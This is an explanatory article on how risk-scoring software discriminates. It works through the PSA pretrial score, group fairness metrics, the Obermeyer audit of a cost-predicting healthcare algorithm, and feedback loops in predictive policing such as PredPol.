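# Discrimination by algorithms in criminal justice, healthcare and finance, and what it shows about software fairness

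## How a scoring system reaches a decision and how discrimination is measured

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that guides decisions about people puts members of some group, such as a race or sex, at an unjustified disadvantage. Most documented cases concern scoring systems, which take recorded facts about a person and return a number for how likely or how large some outcome is, such as a missed court date, next year's medical costs or a loan default. American judges, hospitals and lenders use these numbers to decide whom to release before trial, whom to offer extra care and whom to lend to.

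Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, according to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020). Software engineers took up the subject later. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) dates the first studies under the name "software fairness" to around 2017.

### From target to recorded outcome

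The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simple enough to work through by hand. American courts use it after an arrest, when a judge sets the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) adopted it statewide. It is a table of points and uses no machine learning, but a machine-learning system follows much the same steps.

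The developers of a scoring system first decide what to predict. A court wants to know whether the defendant will come back and whether anyone will get hurt in the meantime, but no database records either in that form. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) therefore predicts three outcomes, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines: failure to appear (the person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar), a new arrest during release, and a new arrest for a violent offense. An arrest is an imperfect proxy for a crime. The score also leaves out things a judge may care about, such as whether the defendant has children to look after.

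According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), the developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from 2001 to 2011, and used about 750,000. They dropped incomplete records and those of people who had stayed in jail, since a person in jail has no chance to skip a hearing. Outcomes exist only for the people whom earlier judges chose to release, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. Lenders have the same problem because they never learn whether an applicant they turned away would have repaid.

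**Inputs.** The developers chose from hundreds of facts, including employment, housing, drug use and mental health. They kept the nine that predicted best, which cover age, the current charge, the criminal record and past missed hearings. Answers from interviews did not improve the predictions. Race is not among the nine, though a criminal record reflects earlier decisions by police and courts.

The **model** is the rule that combines the inputs. Here the developers used logistic regression, a standard method that estimates how much each input multiplies the odds of the outcome, and rounded the results to whole points. Rounding loses some precision, but it lets a defense lawyer check the calculation by hand.

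This example of a risk score uses an invented defendant, a 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Input | Defendant | Points, failure to appear | Points, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21 | not used | 2 |
| Another charge pending | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | one | 2 | 1 |
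| Older missed hearings | none | 0 | not used |
| Prior felony or violent conviction, or sentence to incarceration | none | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **7** |
| **Score on the 1–6 scale** | | **4** | **5** |

The same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different places. In the national data behind the original scale, 48% of people with a new-arrest score of 5 were arrested again. In Boone County, Missouri, the figure is 26%, according to Boone County Adult Court Services' *Public Safety Assessment (P.S.A.) Reference Card*. The scale still ranked the county's defendants by risk, but the national risk levels did not apply there.

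Boone County matches each pair of scores to a release level. The invented defendant's scores, a 4 and a new-arrest score of 5, lead to level 3, which requires a weekly check-in. At 23, the same person would not get the two points for age, so the new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4 and the release level would be 2, with check-ins at least twice a month. Local officials, rather than the PSA's developers, set these thresholds.

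Data alone cannot determine where to set a decision threshold, because the choice also depends on a value judgment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) illustrates this with the choice between releasing and detaining someone. If detention does harm *c*, preventing a crime does good *b*, and the person's risk is *r*, then detention is justified when *r* × *b* is at least *c*, so the threshold is *c*/*b*. Someone who thinks preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm should detain at a risk of 50% or more, and someone who thinks it does four times as much good should detain at 25% or more.

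**Human decision.** The judge makes the final decision and can weigh the facts of the charge, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's circumstances. But Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises courts to limit the kinds of case in which they depart from the presumed level of release conditions, so that departures remain exceptions. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists this step among six points at which harm can arise, since people may interpret a score in ways its developers did not plan for.

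The court records whether the defendant appears, and that record becomes data for the next evaluation. By then, the decision has already affected the record. Boone County's card lists court-date notifications for levels 2 and 3 but not for level 1, and reminders can raise appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent, according to the guide's summary of the research. The appearance rate among high scorers therefore partly reflects the help they got.

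### Measures of difference between groups

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each score is an estimated risk of default of 10%, 30% or 75%. The lender refuses everyone who scores 35% or above. Suppose also that the lender later learns whether each of the 200 applicants would have defaulted if given a loan, which no real lender could learn.

| Score | Group A: people (would default) | Group B: people (would default) |
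|---|---|---|
| 10%, approved | 40 (4) | 70 (7) |
| 30%, approved | 20 (6) | 10 (3) |
| 75%, refused | 40 (30) | 20 (15) |
| **All** | **100 (40)** | **100 (25)** |

The base rate, the share of people for whom the outcome occurs, is 40% in group A and 25% in group B. The other common measures are calculated from the same counts. Here, to "flag" someone means to refuse them the loan.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
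|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged, among everyone | 40/100 = 40% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | flagged, among those who would repay | 10/60 = 17% | 5/75 = 7% |
| False negative rate | not flagged, among those who would default | 10/40 = 25% | 10/25 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | would default, among the flagged | 30/40 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |

Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. It holds when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The scores here are calibrated because 4 of 40 and 7 of 70 are both 10%, 6 of 20 and 3 of 10 are both 30%, and 30 of 40 and 15 of 20 are both 75%.

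The lender is two and a half times as likely to refuse a member of group A who would have repaid as a creditworthy member of group B, yet the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted. Mitchell and colleagues connect the error rates with the perspective of the people being judged, who know or will know how they behave, and the predictive value with that of the decision-maker, who has only the score. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no system can equalize all of these measures at once. This mathematical result underlies the long dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending.

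Which error does more harm depends on what happens to the people the software flags. When they are refused a loan or detained, the harm falls on those flagged wrongly, who are the false positives. When a hospital program gives flagged patients extra nursing, the false negative rate matters more, because the sick patients whom the software missed go without that care.

### Two legal concepts, and why a gap is not yet proof

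American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race. A lender does this openly if it subtracts points from applicants for being Black, and covertly if it chooses another input as a proxy for race.

Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification, and it doesn't require proof of intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer's demand for a high school diploma kept most Black workers from promotion and had little to do with the jobs. The same gap would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that this doctrine can conflict with the rule against disparate treatment, because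 reducing a disparate impact may require attention to race, which that rule restricts.

A gap alone is not enough to show discrimination under either idea. The invented lender holds all 200 people to one standard, and its scores are accurate for both groups. Its refusals and errors differ between the groups because group A has more high-risk applicants. That may well be the result of an injustice, such as a history of lower wages, but the table cannot show this, and changing the formula would not undo it.

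Error rates also change for reasons unrelated to how anyone is treated. Suppose 100 more people from group A apply, all with a score of 10%. The lender approves them, and 90 would repay. The group's false positive rate falls from 10/60 to 10/150, or 7%, the same as group B's, although nobody in the original hundred is better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same argument about arrests. If police began to arrest many low-risk Black residents for minor drug offenses and judges released them, the false positive rate for Black defendants would drop, even though the policing had arguably got worse.

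Calibration is worth checking, but it is a weak guarantee of fairness because a calibrated score can still discriminate. Suppose the lender ignores what it knows about individuals in group A and gives all 100 the group's average risk, 40%. Forty of them would default, so the score remains calibrated. But all 100 are now above the 35% cutoff, including the 40 people whose real risk was 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood. It can happen as easily through carelessness as through malice.

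### Software fairness, between groups and between individuals

Engineers distinguish what a program does from its non-functional properties, such as speed or security. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts fairness among these properties and defines a "fairness bug" as any imperfection that makes a program's behavior depart from the fairness condition its developers required. Under that definition, a team can't test for fairness bugs until it has specified a condition. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) describes research that treats fairness as a requirement to be specified with the others before a system is built. It also reports that practitioners often disagree about which notion of fairness applies.

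There is no agreed definition of software fairness. Under the working definition used here, software is fair when its results do not unjustifiably disadvantage people by group, and developers can specify and test this like any other quality. The definition depends mostly on what counts as unjustifiable, which no formula determines.

All the measures in the lender example concern fairness between groups, which is also the focus of most of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed. Fairness between individuals instead requires that similar people get similar results. Chen and colleagues give the usual formal version, in which *d* measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, *D* measures how different their results are, and *D* should never exceed *d*.

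A system can select two groups at equal rates and still treat individuals differently because of their group. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups receive loans at the same rate, but a purple applicant can be rejected at random despite having enough savings to get a loan if they were green.

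Individual fairness is difficult to apply because somebody has to choose *d*, the measure of how similar two people are. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a school that wants to find students who like math but knows only their majors. If advisers steer math lovers in one group toward economics and in the other toward engineering, two students from different groups with the same major are not alike in the relevant way. A sound measure of similarity would then have to include group membership, which many people expect a fair system to ignore.

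### Three kinds of evidence

Most claims about discriminatory software begin when an outside journalist or researcher obtains a list of decisions, and perhaps what happened afterwards, and compares outcomes between groups. This can establish that a gap exists and how large it is, but it is poor at identifying the cause, since any fact the decision-maker saw and the researcher did not could explain part of the gap. It also covers only people who received a decision. A lender's files leave out people its advertising never reached and contain no repayment records for applicants it refused, so an outsider usually cannot compute the false positive rate in the lender example.

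An experiment that changes only a person's race directly tests whether race affects the decision. Social scientists have long run such tests on people, for example by sending out matched applications under different names. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, classes them as field experiments. The method suits software well because the tester can run the same application twice with one field changed. Galhotra and colleagues call a program causally fair with respect to race if changing race never alters the output, and they measure discrimination as the share of possible inputs for which changing race does alter it.

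If a decision changes when a test changes only race, or a signal of race such as a name, that is strong evidence that race or its signal affects the decision. Finding no change is much weaker evidence that race has no effect, because race can affect the decision through other inputs. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose areas for free same-day delivery, and the software left out minority neighborhoods, often when every neighborhood around them qualified. Race was not an explicit input, so a test that changed only race would have found no effect. It can also be unclear what such a test should change. Changing the name on a form is a clear intervention, but "the same person, but white" may not be, because race affects so much of a person's life.

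The third kind is an audit with access to the model and its data. The auditor can see which target the developers chose, recompute the scores with an input removed, and check calibration for each group. Mitchell and colleagues note that without such access nobody can confirm that race has no direct effect on each individual's decision. The PSA is partly open. Its published tables show that race earns no points and that being 22 or younger adds two to the new-arrest total. Checking whether equal scores mean equal risk for Black and white defendants requires court records. On that question, the developers reported similar failure rates across race and gender, according to Stanford Law School.

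Even with full access, an auditor who finds that a score predicts arrests equally well for everyone still doesn't know whether arrests track crime equally well for everyone. The data also leave out the people whom judges kept in jail. Measuring how much the score changed a judge's decisions requires records of those decisions as well as the model.

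## Predicting health spending instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programs that offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems and insurers use software to help choose which patients receive an offer. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

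Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had unusually good access to its inputs, target and scores, and could link each score to medical records showing how ill the patient turned out to be. They did not name the product, but Optum confirmed the software was its own, according to MarketBeat's *Racial bias in health care software aids whites over blacks* (2019). Optum sells the software as Impact Pro and is part of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer.

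The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people. Each patient received a new score every year, so the data covered about 100,000 patient-years, 11.9% of them from Black patients.

The software used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims. Its developers deliberately left out race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the program. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent the primary care doctor information about the patient and asked whether the program would help.

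### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same health costs, which the score was designed to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed a problem either. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, well over their share of the sample, so the software could even have seemed to favor them.

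The problem appeared when the researchers compared scores with illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone was 0.6 percentage points on the standard test, which earlier research associated with a 30% difference in mortality. These measurements are an important check on the count of conditions, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

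The explanation is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Among those with the same specific illnesses, it was $1,144.

Suppose a Black patient and a White patient each have four chronic conditions and health spending typical of their group. An accurate model of spending gives the Black patient a lower score, because that patient will probably cost less. The Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score. Leaving out race does not prevent this, since last year's costs and procedures already reflect how much care a person tends to receive.

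Black patients in the sample cost more per year on average than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Spending on Black patients was lower only when they were compared with equally ill White patients, so average spending alone would have hidden the shortfall.

Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain these differences, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. They could not tell from their own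 data how much of the $1,801 difference came from each cause.

### Bias from the choice of target

Researchers call this problem label bias ("label" is another word for the target). Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, define it as a systematic error in measuring the outcome developers care about. Random errors in recording illness would make predictions less precise but would not bias them against any group. Spending, however, understates illness more for some people than for others, and a more accurate model of spending will reproduce that difference more closely. Arrest records raise a similar problem when a court wants to predict crime.

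Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on the program. They compared White patients just above a threshold with Black patients just below it, swapping the two whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second number is widely quoted, but it overstates what a better model would achieve. The simulation used the number of conditions patients actually had in the year concerned, which no hospital knows when it assigns places. A working model has to predict illness from the previous year's data, so its effect is smaller.

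To measure it, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. None used race as an input. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

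| Target of the model | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers describe the three models' predictive performance as similar, while the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. "Similar" slightly overstates how close the models were, because the patients picked by the illness model accounted for about a quarter less spending than those picked by the cost model, and about 40% more chronic conditions. A hospital that only wants to find its most expensive patients would do worse with the illness model.

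A care-management program can't prevent most health spending. It saves money mainly by preventing the crises that send people to the emergency room or hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care. The illness model predicted avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model did, and the model built to predict them did better than both. So even a hospital that cared only about saving money had a reason to stop using total cost as its target, which would also have put more Black patients in the top group.

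### How far doctors corrected the score

The score alone did not determine who was enrolled. About 3% of patient-years were above the automatic threshold, but only 1.3% ended in enrollment. Doctors could also recommend patients with much lower scores. If they noticed that some of their patients were sicker than the score implied, they could have made up for part of the error.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the people who enrolled with simulated groups of the same size. In one simulation, they drew patients at random within each score level, keeping that level's real enrollment rate. In another, they kept those rates but chose the patients their own model predicted would have the most chronic conditions.

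| How the program fills its places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest by prediction among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than patients picked at random with the same scores would have been. Enrollment also depended on which clinic a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had lapsed, so this is an imperfect test of medical judgment. Still, the hospital could have got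 most of the improvement by keeping the score and giving doctors a prediction of illness as well.

### The case for cost, and the manufacturer's correction

Obermeyer and colleagues call it reasonable to predict cost. The program exists partly to save money, and sicker people do generally cost more. Every insurer already has complete records of spending, whereas health has no single measure. The rest of the industry had also chosen to predict cost. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten widely used tools, it graded them on how accurately they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

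UnitedHealth publicly defended its software by saying the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. That was true, but the complaint was that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, said that many developers sell cost predictions as measures of "health risks" or "health needs." A hospital that buys a product described this way has little reason to suspect a difference between predicted cost and need.

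Optum also called the findings "misleading," saying that hospitals can and should add their own social and economic data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth described the score as one of many pieces of information and said the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted in the same report, noted that the study covered a single medical center and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The enrollment figures suggest that doctors at this hospital did not make up for the score's flaws, but other hospitals may have used it more carefully.

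After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same error, showing that it was not limited to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients in the national data had a combined total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, which is the 84% reduction in bias that news reports often repeat. Race was still not an input, and the correction needed no special fairness technique. However, the figure measures the remaining difference in illness at equal scores in the company's data, not how many more Black patients enrolled anywhere. At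 publication, the new target was an experiment that the researchers hoped to develop into a better product.

Within days, on October 25, 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not." In December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to five large health companies and two federal agencies to ask how they dealt with biased algorithms (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that those letters had made a great difference, but that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use.

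### Evidence since 2019

The problem extended beyond one company. A 2020 investigation by the health news site STAT found it in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (*Study: Healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care*, 2020). Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues worked with dozens of organizations and reported finding biased algorithms throughout the health system (*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, 2021).

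Cost is still a common target for prediction. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that programs in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, typically choose patients by predicted cost or by predicted emergency and hospital visits. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a model that UC Davis Health in California built to predict such visits. Its developers compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and neighborhood.

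Visits are probably a better target than total cost for this purpose. In the 2019 study, Black patients had more emergency visits and hospital stays than White patients, and the model that predicted avoidable cost selected more Black patients than the one that predicted total cost. But comparing predicted with actual visits can miss the same problem as comparing predicted with actual cost. If some patients stay away from the hospital when they are ill, the model can predict their visits perfectly and still miss their illness.

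Medicare also predicts spending when it decides how much to pay private health plans for each member. Spending is a better target here because the plans have to cover those costs. But the formula is still based on past spending, and Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that it can carry old inequalities in access into future payments. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that researchers found changes to the formula could reduce such disparities without disrupting the payment system.

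Most later confirmations of the original finding come from reanalyzing the same data. The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version, made of artificial patients who statistically resemble the real ones. Researchers can use this version to test the reasoning and try other models, but not to show whether the finding holds at another hospital. The manufacturer's national analysis is much stronger evidence on that point.

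In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic data to find out which patients the score is inaccurate for. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up about a third of the data. It predicted too many for healthier patients.

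This group contained 49% of the Black patient-years and 33% of the White ones, so part of the racial gap arose because the score underestimated how ill very sick people of both races were. The rest arose between patients in the same group, where the score underestimated illness by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for White patients. Training a model on illness instead of cost removed most of the overall gap, leaving a difference of 0.13 conditions. It also removed a gap between women and men that a check by race alone would have missed.

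Changing the inputs can help when no better target is available. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept future cost as the target and trained two models on the synthetic data, one with all 150 available inputs, including past spending, race, sex and age, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

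More information made the larger model better at predicting cost and worse at finding illness. If two patients have the same recorded illnesses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year too, but may only have better access to care. In general, an input does harm if, among people with the same other inputs, the recorded target rises with it while the true outcome falls or stays the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved this for models in which the input has a linear effect. Their experiment removed past spending and demographic facts together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

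It may also be possible to spot a bad prediction target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examines the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased target using data from only 1,024 patients.

The more serious challenge to the 2019 study is that, like the software it criticized, it assumes the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the program. Randomized trials of care management have had mixed results, and a well-known one in Camden, New Jersey, found no reduction in hospital use. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who is extremely ill but can benefit little from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin might benefit a lot.

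Researchers tested this approach on 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all from the 30% at highest risk. Some clinics kept contacting patients in order of predicted risk, while others switched to predicted benefit, the number of emergency visits and hospital stays the program would probably prevent. The clinics that switched had about 92 fewer visits and stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected from the comparison, with consistent effects across racial groups. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and most of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the program and earns its money from such reductions. If the result holds up elsewhere, the number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for what a program should predict, though a much better one than spending.

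## Predicting arrests instead of crime

Police and courts that want to predict crime have no complete record of it, much as hospitals that want to predict illness have no complete record of who is ill. In 2020 the police heard about only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). Drug offenses usually have no victim to report them. Developers therefore rely on police records, and often on arrests. The PSA, COMPAS and PATTERN (the score that federal prisons use) all predict new arrests.

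An arrest depends on what a person did and on whether an officer was there to notice and chose to act. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, agrees with civil rights groups that arrest data mainly reflect the decisions of police and prosecutors. This claim is more plausible for drug possession than for murder.

Suppose two neighborhoods, Eastside and Westside, have equal populations and 100 drug offenses each per month. The police work 30 patrol shifts a month in Eastside and 10 in Westside, and each shift uncovers 1% of the neighborhood's offenses. The police therefore make 30 arrests a month in Eastside and 10 in Westside, although the two neighborhoods have the same offense rate.

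A model trained on these records would estimate Eastside residents' risk to be three times that of Westside residents. It would be calibrated for arrests, as the hospital software was for costs, because Eastside residents are arrested three times as often.

### How a feedback loop forms

The problem can get worse when the predictions also determine where the police go. Suppose the department now moves five shifts each month to whichever neighborhood had more arrests the month before.

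| Month | Offenses, Eastside and Westside | Patrol shifts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 100 | 30 and 10 | 30 and 10 |
| 2 | 100 and 100 | 35 and 5 | 35 and 5 |
| 3 | 100 and 100 | 40 and 0 | 40 and 0 |

By the third month, nobody patrols Westside, so its offenses no longer enter the records and the department cannot discover its mistake. Dividing shifts in proportion to last month's arrests would be more cautious, but it would not correct the error, because the department would send 30 shifts to Eastside and 10 to Westside every month.

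Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process with police data from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of software that predicts where crime will happen. PredPol's founders adapted it from a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. For each square on a map, the predicted rate at time *t* is

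μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where μ is the square's background rate, the *tᵢ* are the times of its past crimes, θ sets how much each crime adds and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The only inputs are the type, place and time of recorded crimes.

To estimate drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

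The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. In another simulation, they assumed police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The predicted rates in targeted areas rose further and further above the rates elsewhere.

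The comparison with drug use assumes that a national survey is roughly right for Oakland and that people commit drug offenses near home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends the second assumption by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. It also points out that the feedback result doesn't depend on accurate drug-use estimates. Extra patrols must still produce extra records for that result to hold, and the 20% figure was an assumption that couldn't be checked against real patrols, because Oakland's police had not used the software this way.

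*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of predictive policing. In the model, an urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each crime recorded in area B. Every day, the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

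When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, with odds that depend only on the starting number of balls of each color, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols eventually go to B, though dividing them in proportion to crime would send it only 52%. An area's chance of gaining a ball is its crime rate multiplied by its current share of the balls, so B's higher rate increases its share, which brings it more patrols and increases its share again.

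Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. But when Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight in a simulation with the Oakland data, the patrols still did not settle at the correct division.

Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often police visit the area. In the first month of the invented example, Eastside gets 75% of patrols, so the department would discard 75% of its 30 arrests and keep 7.5 on average. Westside gets 25%, so the department would discard 25% of its 10 arrests and also keep 7.5. The records would then show equal crime in both areas. A police department could do this without changing the vendor's software, because the correction applies only to the input data. In simulations of PredPol, the corrected predictions were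 still noisy but varied around the right division.

The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol and that residents report it at its true rate. If officers search more people per shift in Eastside, the corrected records will still overstate crime there. The correction also cannot recover anything from an area that no longer has patrols, like Westside in month 3.

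### PredPol in use

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, advised police departments not to predict drug crimes because officers have too much discretion over them. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the software used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves." The Oakland simulation is therefore a poor guide to how the company meant its product to work. But The Markup found four departments that predicted drug crimes anyway, and the crime reports departments supplied also included incidents reported by officers.

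The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo obtained predictions that the company had left on an unsecured server. They analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 police agencies from 2018 to 2021. On average, the neighborhoods with the most predictions had a Black population share 28% higher than their jurisdiction as a whole, a Latino share 16% higher and a white share 17% lower. In 27 of the 38 jurisdictions, these neighborhoods also had a larger share of low-income households.

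The company's founders had found such a gap in a 2018 study, which estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They devised a version with a smaller gap, but its predictions matched later crime reports less well, and the company did not adopt it. MacDonald said the new version would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

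He may have been right, since a gap in predictions does not show that the software overstated crime in Black and Latino neighborhoods. Showing that would require a measure of crime independent of the police, like Lum and Isaac's drug survey. Crime reports would not work, because white victims report violent crime less often than Black or Latino victims do, and people earning at least $50,000 a year report crime 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. These differences would shift predictions toward poorer, less white neighborhoods, but they probably explain only part of the gap.

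There was also little sign that the predictions changed what police did. In the 11 jurisdictions that provided arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. Places with many predictions already had high arrest rates. The software may mostly have directed officers to places they would have patrolled anyway. If so, it could reproduce an existing bias without starting a new feedback loop.

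A field trial in Los Angeles gives better evidence on what happens when officers do receive predictions. From November 2011 to January 2013, officers in three police divisions got a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a crime analyst picked them on the others, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested.

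Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did the opportunities to make them, because the algorithm chose places with more crime. The share of crimes that led to an arrest was about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%). Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly.

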